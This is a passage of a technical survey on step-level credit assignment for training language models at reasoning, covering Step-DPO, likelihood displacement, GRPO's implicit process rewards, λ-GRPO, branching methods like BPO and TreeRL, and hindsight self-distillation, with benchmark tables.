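The method raised one existing reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, from 87.6 to 91.1. Training the same model on pairs of whole responses gave 88.4. The method also raised accuracy on human-labeled mathematics steps from 61.0% to 68.1%. The correlation between a response's length and its score fell from 0.37 to 0.05, so the new model was much less likely to score long responses higher. Training on pairs that kept their shared prefix gave a slightly lower RewardBench score than training on pairs with different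 prefixes, 90.8 against 91.1, so these results give no evidence that the shared prefix itself helped.

Averaging over more responses per node reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't remove the reward model's bias, a problem that a reliable verifier doesn't have. If the reward model scores a confident tone higher, every response that follows a confident sentence gets a higher score, and the average will show a large and stable advantage for that sentence.

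A trainer can also ask a general-purpose model to compare the branches directly. Lu, Dou and colleagues asked four open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to choose among five answers to each GSM8K problem. Choosing at random would have been right 62.6% of the time. When the models compared answers two at a time, they were right 59% to 61% of the time. Asking them to reason first raised the best result to about 70%, roughly the same as taking the most common answer. Current models judge far better than these did, but a trainer can still test any judge on problems with known answers to see whether it beats random choice before relying on it elsewhere.

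Using several different models as judges may help with mistakes that one model makes repeatedly. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement among different models can outperform a PRM at judging reasoning. The gain depends on the models making different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time, compared with 70% if they all make the same mistakes.

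Researchers still check the other sources against human judgment. In the ProcessBench comparison, the PRM trained on human labels performed best with less than a third as much data, and it generalized to harder problems than the annotators had seen. People are too slow to compare every branch during training, so they should probably review a sample of the cases where automated judges disagree and a random sample of the cases where they agree. Without the random sample, people would never see a mistake that all the judges share.

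## Training on step-level preference pairs

Once a trainer has judged two continuations, the simplest way to use the verdict is to train on the pair with DPO. Let $s$ be the shared prefix, $a$ the preferred continuation and $b$ the rejected one. As in any DPO pair, the shared opening cancels, which leaves this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(b \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid s)}\right]$$

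Gradient descent on this loss moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) - \nabla \log \pi(b \mid s)\big]$$

In the algebra example, training on a pair that splits at step 3 therefore does not directly raise or lower the probability of steps 1 and 2, whereas GRPO penalizes them in every failed rollout.

Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO*, point out the same cancellation but see it as a weakness, because shared steps leave a smaller margin $m$ between the two responses. But a small margin doesn't weaken the update, because the factor $\sigma(-m)$ increases as $m$ decreases. And since the shared steps cancel, they can't obscure the difference between the suffixes.

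The prefix's probabilities can still change even though its terms cancel, because the same parameters produce every token. For example, making a minus sign less likely at step 3 can also change the probability of minus signs in steps 1 and 2. The cancellation also doesn't assign credit among the tokens after the split. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is the same for all of them, so if both continuations run to the end of the solution, DPO pushes the probability of every token up in the preferred one and down in the other. To credit only step 3, a trainer has to end both continuations after that step.

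### Training on the first wrong step alone

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, introduced a widely used method that does this. It builds each pair as follows:

1. The model solves problems with known answers, using a prompt that makes it number its steps. The trainer keeps the solutions with wrong answers.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks each solution step by step until the first error. That step becomes the rejected one, and everything before it becomes the prefix.
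3. The model continues from the prefix several times. The trainer keeps the continuations that reach the right answer and takes the first step of one as the preferred step. A person or GPT-4 can remove replacements that are themselves wrong.
4. The model trains on the two steps with the loss above.

One of their examples is to find the smallest positive $x$ such that $x + 4609$ leaves the same remainder as 2104 when divided by 12. The shared prefix correctly reaches −2505. The rejected step adds 12 until the number is positive, but gives $-2505 + 12 \cdot 210$ as 30 instead of 15. The preferred step divides by 12 instead and correctly gets 3. The two steps differ in method as well as arithmetic, so even though the pair compares single steps, DPO penalizes the workable plan of adding 12s along with the arithmetic mistake.

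The dataset had about 10,000 pairs, and training took fewer than 500 updates. Accuracy on MATH rose from 54.8% to 55.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and from 61.7% to 64.7% for the 72-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.3 points for the smaller model and 1.0 points for the larger one.

Lai and colleagues also compared the method with ordinary DPO, using 5,000 training pairs for each:

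| Accuracy on MATH | Before | DPO | Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 |

The gap for the smaller model is weak evidence because each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The gap for the larger model is more convincing. Doubling the data to 10,000 pairs added another 0.6 points for the larger model and nothing for the smaller one.

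Finding the first error takes the most effort, and later work has tried to avoid that effort. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which uses Step-DPO as a baseline, gets the step labels from a PRM instead of GPT-4. *Step-Controlled DPO* generates wrong solutions with errors that start at a chosen step, so the position of the first error is already known.

### Using more than one step

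Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that training on the first wrong step ignores useful information in the rest of the solution. Their method compares whole solutions and gives each step its own weight in the gradient. If a PRM gives step $i$ a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1, the weights are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(preferred)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(rejected)}$$

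Training gives the most weight to high-scoring steps in the preferred solution and low-scoring steps in the rejected one. The PRM's training data takes little work to produce. It consists of 32 sampled solutions per problem, with every step labeled 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The table gives accuracy on MATH and then GSM8K:

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
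|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 / 77.7 | 24.8 / 70.7 | 28.9 / 79.6 | 30.5 / 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6 / 78.5 | 23.4 / 62.3 | 31.8 / 80.1 | 35.0 / 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 51.7 / 86.4 | 51.7 / 87.3 | 52.9 / 86.6 | 53.2 / 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 53.9 / 88.3 | 20.0 / 27.3 | 54.9 / 88.4 | 55.4 / 89.3 |

Full-Step-DPO did best throughout, although it beat Step-DPO on MATH by only 0.3 and 0.5 points for the two stronger models. On two harder test sets, Full-Step-DPO improved seven of eight results, while Step-DPO lowered five of the eight.

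It is less clear that step-level credit produced these gains. Xu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, so no step can get more than $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times the weight of another in the same solution. The scores also estimate the chance of success after each step, not how much the step changed that chance. In the failed algebra solution, the sign error would get about 1.3 times the weight of the correct step before it. If the next line followed validly from the error and left a 5% chance of success, it would get slightly more weight than the error.

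The weights in each solution also add up to one, so a long solution no longer contributes more than a short one. That alone could make training more stable than with ordinary DPO. But Xu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when $\gamma$ was very low or very high, which suggests the scores help somewhat.

Other methods get more comparisons by building trees. MCTS-DPO, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more samples on the branches that look most promising. It then pairs steps with high and low estimated action values. The rewards used to estimate those values come from the model's evaluation of its own steps, so its mistakes can carry over into the pairs. *CPL* (2024) argues that pairs built around the first error explore too few alternatives. It also adds advantage estimates to the DPO loss, because how much better one step is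 than the other varies greatly from pair to pair.

TPO trains the model to rank ten solutions per problem instead of selecting pairs. Many of the solutions branch from a correct one, and ChatGPT scores each solution to produce the ranking. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.2% to 54.4%, compared with 50.9% for DPO. TPO also reweights steps by how similar they are across solutions, to compensate for shared text. Removing the reweighting lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, while removing the ranking lowered it by 2.4, so most of the benefit came from using more solutions. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the same model's score fell from 75.0% to 65.9%.

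### Preferences based on advantage

A trainer can also choose pairs by advantage, without asking which step is wrong. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, proved that with the right pairs, DPO is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues give a version of the theorem for GPO. Suppose the reference model writes both steps from the same prefix, and preferences between them follow the Bradley-Terry model with advantage as the reward. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss then also maximizes

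$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\, \exp\big(A(s_i,a_i)/\beta\big)\Big]$$

This is advantage-weighted learning, in which the model imitates its own earlier steps and gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. The proof uses the fact that DPO recovers whatever reward lies behind the preferences. With advantage as that reward, the best policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

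In the algebra example, the advantages are +0.25 and −0.50. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of the correct line rises from 0.67 to 0.90, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it rises to above 0.999.

The theorem assumes noisy preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an advantage gap of 0.75 means the correct line is preferred in only 68% of comparisons. Step-DPO always marks the correct line as preferred, so DPO has no finite optimum, because the loss keeps falling as the ratio between the two lines' probabilities grows. The theorem therefore explains which steps become more likely, but in practice how much their probabilities change depends on when training stops.

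GPO's procedure also differs from the one the theorem covers, which Yu and colleagues call a "conceptual variant". GPO samples four continuations after each step and calls the step with the highest estimated advantage critical. It then keeps everything up to and including that step, samples new continuations, and pairs a good one with a bad one. Because both responses in a pair share the critical step, its probability cancels out of the DPO loss. The model therefore learns how to continue after the critical step, whereas the theorem is about learning which step to take.

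In the failed algebra solution, steps 1 and 2 have the highest advantage, at +0.05 each. If GPO selects step 2, the new continuations diverge at step 3, which is the right place. In a solution with the correct expansion, GPO would select step 3, and the pair would train the model only on the remaining algebra.

The choice is also noisy because each step gets only four samples. The standard error of an estimated advantage is about 0.35 when the success rate is near one half. In one of the paper's examples, the selected step counts the seventh object in a list as the fifth. Such a mistake should normally have a negative advantage, so either the estimate was wrong or the model often corrected the mistake afterwards.

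GPO still did better than ordinary DPO on all seven benchmarks. These are five of the results, for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model:

| Training | Mixed reasoning (BBH) | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 71.6 | 86.5 | 38.8 | 13.3 |
| DPO | 63.2 | 82.4 | 86.1 | 48.3 | 20.0 |
| GPO with DPO | 64.3 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 51.9 | 26.7 |

The AIME gain is two problems out of 30, but the consistency across benchmarks is better evidence. Preparing the data took 1.8 times as long. Yu and colleagues also used PPO to test whether the choice of step matters. On MATH, continuing from the selected step gave 87.9%, while continuing from a random step gave 79.9%, about the same as ordinary PPO.

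In their paper on incorrect data, Setlur and colleagues also simplified their theorem in practice. They estimated the chance of success after each step of a failed solution, cut the solution at the first step where that chance was lowest, and paired the shortened solution with a separate correct one. Training on these pairs matched the accuracy of supervised training on eight times as many synthetic problems, while DPO on ordinary pairs didn't improve on the supervised model. But the two responses in these pairs don't have to share a prefix, and DPO can still penalize correct steps before the cut, so the result mainly supports ending the rejected response at the decisive mistake.

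### From avoiding mistakes to correcting them

Step-DPO teaches a model to avoid a wrong step but not what to do after writing one. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses Step-DPO as the first of two training stages. In the second stage, the shared prefix includes the wrong step. The preferred continuation flags the mistake and gives the correct step, while the rejected one continues without correcting it. Like any pairs that share a prefix containing the error, these train the model to repair the mistake rather than avoid it. In the algebra example, both continuations would start after $12 - x - 5$.

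The second stage used 8,416 pairs built from Step-DPO's original data. Across seven models and four benchmarks, Step-DPO alone raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, and both stages together raised it by 2.3. Adding GPT-4o's explanations of each mistake increased the gain to 2.6.

The benefit varied greatly between models. Qwen2-7B's average accuracy rose by 0.2 points after the first stage and 2.5 after both, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gained 4.8 of its 5.2 points in the first stage. Several newer models gained less, perhaps because they already corrected themselves more often. The two-stage models also received more training than the Step-DPO models, which may explain some of the difference between them.

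### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO trains a model to widen the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, but this gap can grow even while both responses become less likely. Pal and colleagues described this failure in *Smaug* (2024), and Razin and colleagues studied it as "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). The risk is greater when the two responses are nearly identical, as they tend to be when steps are compared carefully.

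Suppose the preferred response continues "$+\,5 =$" and the rejected one "$-\,5 =$". The model already writes the plus sign 95% of the time. It then writes "5" and "=" with probability 0.90 each after a plus sign and 0.60 each after a minus sign. The two contexts are so similar that making either token less likely in one also makes it less likely in the other. For simplicity, suppose each token's log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$) change by the same amount in both contexts.

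Raising the log-odds of "5" slightly increases its log-probability in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.10 in the preferred response and 0.40 in the rejected one. This would narrow the gap, so DPO lowers the log-odds of "5" instead, and does the same to "=". For each unit by which it raises the log-odds of the plus sign, it lowers those of the other two tokens by 0.30. A large update of one unit has this effect:

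| Probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plus sign | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| "5" after the plus sign | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| "=" after that | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Whole preferred continuation | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Whole rejected continuation | 0.018 | 0.005 |

The loss falls because the preferred continuation goes from about 43 to about 140 times as likely as the rejected one. But the model is now less likely to write the correct line. The lost probability goes to other continuations, and nothing in the pair ensures that they are good.

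The failure isn't inevitable. If the model could adjust the two contexts independently, the preferred continuation would become more likely. If it gave the later tokens a lower probability after the plus sign than after the minus sign, the update would make those tokens more likely in both contexts. Ending each response at the sign prevents the problem in this example, which is an advantage of the single-token pairs from Pivotal Token Search. But Razin and colleagues show that displacement can happen even with single tokens, because real models compute the scores of all tokens from the same internal state.

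*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a related imbalance in which DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones. This doesn't by itself make the preferred response less likely. Qwen2-7B's drop from 88.3% to 27.3% on GSM8K under ordinary DPO could be a case of displacement, but accuracy alone can't confirm it. A trainer should therefore track the log-probability of the preferred response separately from the margin.

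One remedy is to add a loss term that directly raises the preferred response's probability. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* uses the negative log-likelihood for this and describes it as crucial. In the example above, giving this term a little under half the weight of the DPO update is enough to stop the preferred continuation from losing probability. *Smaug*'s DPO-Positive instead adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred response is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. For the prefix to still cancel, the trainer has to compute either term over the suffix alone, not the whole response.

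The trainer can also choose pairs by how much the two responses differ. Razin and colleagues propose filtering out pairs whose internal representations are too similar. Pal and colleagues also tried pairing the correct and incorrect responses that differ most in their text. Setlur, Garg and colleagues found that this pairing improved on ordinary DPO but did worse than cutting the failed solution at its decisive step. Pairing very different responses reduces the risk of displacement but makes it harder to isolate the step that mattered.

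### Pairs that no longer match the model

Preference pairs work best when the model being trained could have written both steps. Lai and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite the wrong steps. Training on those corrections raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 54.8% to 55.1%, while training on replacements the model had generated raised it to 55.8%. The difference is small, but there is good reason to expect it.

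Suppose the model gives GPT-4's correction a probability of one in a trillion. If training makes the correction a hundred times as likely, the margin grows by $0.4 \times \ln 100 \approx 1.8$ with the $\beta$ that Lai and colleagues used for this model. This alone cuts the factor $\sigma(-m)$ from 0.50 to 0.14, so the pair has already lost most of its influence on training when the model still almost never writes the correction.

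Pairs also become stale as the model changes. Once the model has mostly stopped making a mistake, training on a pair that penalizes it has little effect. The model may also stop reaching the pair's prefix. Or it may get better at continuing from a step that used to fail, which makes the old preference wrong. DPO on a fixed dataset can't detect these changes because it never samples new responses.

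This makes the later tests of Step-DPO harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues trained MetaMath-Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on the published pairs, which neither model had written. The self-correction study used the same 2024 pairs for all seven of its models, including Qwen3-8B, whose average accuracy didn't change after Step-DPO. Small gains in these tests may be partly due to mismatched data rather than a weakness of training on single steps.

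The remedy is to generate new pairs from the current model during training. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* does this in rounds, and the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-Chat improved over those rounds. For step-level pairs, each round also requires finding the errors again and sampling new replacements, which removes much of the efficiency of training on a small fixed dataset.

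## Training on groups of continuations from one prefix

A preference pair compares two continuations, but GRPO samples a group of rollouts for every prompt, and some of them begin with the same words. Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that wherever rollouts share a beginning, GRPO behaves as if it had a PRM, even though the verifier scores only final answers.

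### The step rewards inside GRPO

The proof arranges a group as a tree with the prompt at the root. Rollouts that open with the same tokens run along one branch until they differ, and there the branch forks. Each stretch between forks is a step. If $B$ is the set of rollouts that pass through it, the step's reward and advantage are

$$R_B = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} r_i, \qquad \hat{A}_B = \frac{R_B - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

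where $r_i$ is the final reward of rollout $i$, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group, as in ordinary GRPO.

Sullivan and Koller give an example with six rollouts. The third has a reward of 1, the fourth and fifth have 0, and the other three have 0.5, so the group mean is 0.42. The third, fourth and fifth start with the tokens J, K and L, and the fourth and fifth also share the next two, N and Q.

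| Stretch of text | Rollouts through it | Mean reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| J, K, L | Third, fourth and fifth | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| N, Q | Fourth and fifth | 0 | −1.11 |
| Rest of the third rollout | Third | 1 | +1.55 |
| Rest of the fourth or fifth | One each | 0 | −1.11 |

The opening of the best rollout in the group therefore has a negative advantage. Plain GRPO gives every token of the third rollout an advantage of +1.55 and every token of the other two −1.11. But the model assigns J, K and L the same probabilities in all three rollouts, so the three updates to those tokens add up to three times −0.22.

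The equivalence is exact only when every token in the group has the same weight in the loss and the trainer makes a single update per batch. The original version of GRPO divides each rollout's loss by its length, so a shared opening counts for less in a long rollout than in a short one. Common training software now uses equal weights.

To see how often rollouts overlap, Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. With six rollouts per group, only 12 of 6,700 trees had no forks below the root. With 36 per group, all 1,100 trees had at least one. However, two rollouts can create such a fork by sharing a single opening token that the others lack. The proportion of each rollout's text that was shared with other rollouts is more informative. It rose steeply as accuracy on the validation problems levelled off, because the model's rollouts were becoming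 more alike.

Li and colleagues report that for a different model, Qwen3-8B, a failed rollout and a successful one from the same group shared a median of 58 tokens on AIME 2025 problems. Rollouts could be up to 4,096 tokens long.

### What the hidden step rewards leave out

Every token after a rollout's last fork gets credit based only on the final outcome. If two rollouts diverge after 58 tokens and each runs to 1,000, this applies to about 94% of each rollout. *SPPO* (2026), like Yao and colleagues, instead describes GRPO as treating the whole response as a single action. Both descriptions are consistent with the same arithmetic, but the single-action description better fits most of the text in a long solution.

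The equivalence also means the hidden PRM contains no extra information. A trainer who built the tree, averaged the rewards and trained on the averages would get the same update GRPO already makes.

The baseline is a further difference from true step-level credit. GRPO subtracts an estimate of $V$ at the prompt, not $V$ at the prefix just before the step. In the algebra example the two scores can disagree about whether a step helped:

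| Step | V before the step | Q of the step | Advantage | Q minus V at the prompt (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct expansion | 0.60 | 0.85 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Sign error | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| Later correction of the sign error | 0.10 | 0.45 | +0.35 | −0.05 |

The correction more than quadruples the chance of success, yet it scores slightly below zero against the group mean, because even a repaired solution does worse than a typical one. Every other step the model could take at that prefix also has 0.40 subtracted from its score, so steps that miss the mistake score even lower. Because the model samples each step in proportion to its probability, this shared shift cancels out on average over many groups, and the average update makes the correction more likely.

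A baseline that depends only on the prefix does not change the average direction of training, so the group mean adds noise without biasing it. This noise matters because one group rarely contains several rollouts that share a late prefix.

### Counting each shared step once

Sullivan and Koller argue that GRPO gives too much weight to steps that many rollouts share. If eight rollouts share a good opening, the update to that opening is eight times as strong, and the model may stop exploring other openings. If they share an opening that usually fails, the model may stop producing it before learning the one continuation that works. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of rollouts that share its step. In the six-rollout example, the opening shared by J, K and L then gets −0.22 once instead of three times. That opening still becomes less likely, and Sullivan and Koller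 acknowledge that λ-GRPO only reduces the risk of losing such openings too early.

They first tested the correction on an artificial task in which a small model chooses left or right at each step down a four-level tree. One path earns 1, nearby paths earn a negative reward, and all other paths earn 0.7. By the end of training, GRPO took the best path between 0% and 40% of the time, depending on the rewards, and λ-GRPO took it between 36% and 75% of the time. In at least one setting, the GRPO models learned to take the best path early in training but later stopped taking it.

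They then trained two small language models on mathematics, with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks:

| Model | Drift penalty | Untrained | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | No | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Yes | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | No | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
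| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Yes | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of the 20 individual results and reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many steps. The largest gain came where ordinary GRPO had made the model worse, so some of it may reflect more stable training. The uncertainty on a single benchmark was also large, up to about nine points on AIME 2024.

GRPO's baseline error cancels only because common steps count more often than rare ones. Dividing by the number of rollouts makes each step count once, so the error no longer cancels. It pushes the model towards its rarer next steps after a prefix that is better than the group mean, and towards its more common ones after a worse prefix. λ-GRPO may therefore work partly by encouraging exploration from promising prefixes, which would fit its success on the artificial task.

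### Branching on purpose

GRPO already uses whatever overlap between rollouts occurs by chance, so a trainer who wants to assign credit more finely has to make rollouts share more text or compare them with a better baseline. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does both. Its method, BPO, trains agents, which are models that act in a software environment by running commands or clicking through web pages. Returning to an earlier point requires restoring the environment as well as the text, so the trainer saves a snapshot of the environment.

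BPO first samples one complete rollout, the backbone. It picks the steps where the model's entropy was highest, restores the environment to each, and samples several alternatives to the end. If $K$ siblings start from the same state and sibling $k$ earns $G_k$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_k = G_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} G_j$$

The average leaves out the sibling's own result because including it would pull the baseline towards that result and shrink the advantage. In the algebra example, suppose four siblings start after step 2 and three succeed. Each successful one gets 1 − 2/3 = +1/3, and the failed one gets 0 − 1 = −1. The other siblings are a fair sample of what the model does from that prefix, so their average is an unbiased estimate of $V$ there, and the formula gives an unbiased estimate of the advantage.

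The main argument for siblings is that they reduce noise. If $s_0$ is the prompt and $s_t$ the prefix at the branch, the variance of the final reward splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(R \mid s_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(R \mid s_t)\big] + \text{Var}\big(V(s_t)\big)$$

The prefix has already determined the second part. This part affects the advantage when we compare rollouts from the prompt, but it cancels when we compare siblings, because they share the prefix. With the same number of rollouts, the variance of the advantage falls by $\frac{K}{K-1}\text{Var}(V(s_t))$. In measurements by He and colleagues, the variation in the size of BPO's updates was 42% to 58% of GRPO's.

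They also prove that later branch points reduce the variance further, but this is a poor reason to branch late. In the algebra example, branching after step 3 removes that step's effect from the noise, but it also removes all the evidence about the sign error.

To credit the shared prefix, BPO passes the siblings' advantages back to earlier steps, reducing them by 5% for each step. But the advantages at each branch point add up to zero, so the prefix gets no credit if all the siblings pass theirs back equally. If only the backbone does, the prefix's credit averages zero whether the prefix was good or bad. He et al. state that the whole update is unbiased, but this can hold only from the first branch point onwards, because comparing siblings gives no information about the text they share.

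A trainer therefore still needs ordinary rollouts from the prompt. Samanta and colleagues kept these rollouts when they reset solutions to a step the model itself chose. Turning off the passing back in BPO lowered its success rate by 1.8 to 2.4 points, which this argument doesn't explain.

The results were strong. Success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in a simulated online shop (WebShop), a text-based household (ALFWorld) and a set of real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) were:

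| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.1 | 60.5 | 24.0 |
| VinePPO | 63.5 | 61.2 | 25.1 |
| BPO | 67.8 | 66.4 | 29.8 |

These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of about one to two points. BPO reached GRPO's final success rate in about 38% fewer updates. Saving a snapshot took up to two seconds, compared with three minutes for a rollout on the software bugs, so total training time also fell, by 33% to 39%.

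BPO's usual tree has 13 rollouts and GRPO had eight, so He and colleagues subsampled the tree to match. In a separate test, ordinary rollouts with a budget of 13 reached only 62.4% on WebShop. The number of rollouts therefore explains little of the gain, and the choice of branch points explains more. Random branch points gave 64.5%, the highest-entropy ones 67.8%, and the lowest-entropy ones 60.8%, which is worse than not branching. At low-entropy points the model is confident and writes nearly the same continuation each time, so the siblings differ too little for a useful comparison.

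### Trees and segments for reasoning

*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) branches in ordinary reasoning text, where no snapshot is needed. For each prompt, it generates six solutions, picks the two least likely tokens in each, and samples two new continuations from each of those positions. This produces 30 complete solutions for roughly as many generated tokens as 16 independent ones, because the branches reuse their prefixes.

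The value of a step is the share of correct solutions among those that pass through it. If $n$ solutions do, the step's score is

$$\frac{\big[V(s) - V(\text{root})\big] + \big[V(s) - V(\text{parent})\big]}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first bracket is GRPO's hidden step reward before normalization, and the second is the advantage that GRPO leaves out. In the algebra example, the brackets for the correction are −0.05 and +0.35, so this useful step now has a positive score. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ is a compromise between GRPO, which counts a shared step $n$ times, and λ-GRPO, which counts it once.

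Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 41.6% with independent solutions to 44.5% for a 14-billion-parameter model, and by 2.1 and 1.3 points for two other models. Removing the second bracket lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing the division by $\sqrt{n}$ lowered it by 1.9. But when Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 30 solutions, accuracy fell to about 41.3%, no better than with 16 independent ones. Much of the benefit seems to come from having more solutions to train on for the same generation budget, and less from better credit assignment. Generation also took about twice as long, because the branches wait for the first solutions to finish.

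*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the size of the step by dividing a solution into segments that need not make sense on their own. One version estimates $V$ at each segment boundary with extra rollouts, as VinePPO does, but places a boundary only after every five low-probability tokens. A second version builds a tree that branches six ways at each of three levels, producing 216 complete solutions per prompt. A segment's value is the average value of its children, and its advantage is that value minus the mean value of its siblings. Every branch is also used for training, unlike the rollouts in VinePPO.

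Both versions update only the tokens to which the model gave a low probability, since the others can hardly affect success. On GSM8K with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 45.7% and the version with extra rollouts reached 56.7%. GRPO with the same restriction on which tokens to update reached 53.6%, so the restriction alone closed more than two-thirds of the gap without any estimate of a step's value.

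For longer solutions, Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with the tree. Its accuracy on MATH500 depended on how much text it was allowed to write:

| Token limit | Untrained | GRPO | Segment tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

The large gains disappear when the model has enough tokens to finish. Training apparently taught it to reach the answer in fewer tokens, which is valuable, but helped it solve few additional problems.

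*It Takes 8 Tokens* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker model to generate most of the branches. The model in training generates the first 50 tokens and two eight-token branches, and the weaker model generates six more branches of the same length. The model in training then completes every solution, but the update applies only to the eight tokens of each branch, so they aren't credited or blamed together with everything generated afterwards. Accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 62.3% for GRPO, and training ran 3.55 times as fast.

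The outside branches help because on hard problems the model's own attempts tend to fail in the same way. On problems the model had failed in four attempts, eight ordinary attempts produced a correct answer 18% of the time, compared with 23% for attempts with an inserted branch.

### Agents that return to the same state

Agents offer a way to get sibling comparisons without sampling any extra branches. Different rollouts of the same task often pass through the same web page or the same room. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) collects the actions that rollouts took from each such state and compares what they earned afterwards. The resulting score joins the usual one for the whole rollout, in a formula that *State2State* (2026) gives as

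$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega A^S(a_t)$$

where $A^E$ compares the whole rollout $\tau$ with others for the same task, $A^S$ compares the action with others from the same state, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the second comparison. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred across rollouts. Early in training, over a fifth of the groups held ten or more actions although there were only eight rollouts, so some agents must have been going round in circles.

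*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) raises the objection that repeated states can hide different progress on the task. For example, two agents may be on the same page, but one has already put the right item in its basket while the other has just arrived. Comparing them then mixes the quality of their next action with the quality of what they did before, and the prefix values no longer cancel.

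Yao and colleagues instead merge the repeated states to join all the rollouts into a graph. They work backwards from the final rewards to estimate each state's value, then credit an action with the value of the state it reaches minus the value of the state it leaves. An action's score therefore draws on every rollout that passed through the next state, not only the rollout containing that action. The estimate still depends on merging the right states.

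*Tracking the Moving Frontier* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group with the agent's recent history in the same states, so each update needs only one new rollout per task. The comparison then includes actions from slightly older versions of the model, which may have made worse choices later in the rollout.

None of this carries over directly to written solutions, because the state there is the entire prefix. Once two solutions differ by a word, they never share a state again. *STAPO* (2026) groups free-text observations by similarity, but in mathematics this can group a correct line with one that has a sign error.

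### Showing the model a solution that worked

Hindsight self-distillation, which Li and colleagues introduced in June 2026, handles the overlap within a group differently. The model processes its own rollout again with a successful one in its context, and the trainer checks where the model's predictions change. This requires no branches or estimates of $V$.

1. The model writes eight rollouts for a problem, and the verifier scores them.
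2. For each rollout, the trainer picks another from the group that succeeded, at random. If none did, it uses only the correct answer.
3. The model processes the rollout twice. As the student, it sees the problem and the rollout so far. As the teacher, it also sees the correct answer and the successful rollout.
4. The trainer updates the student's prediction at each token towards the teacher's.

The signal for a token $y_t$ is the change in its log-probability,

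$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the problem, $c$ is the extra material that the teacher sees, and $y_{<t}$ is the rollout so far. The actual loss compares the two predictions over the whole vocabulary, so the student also learns which token the teacher prefers.

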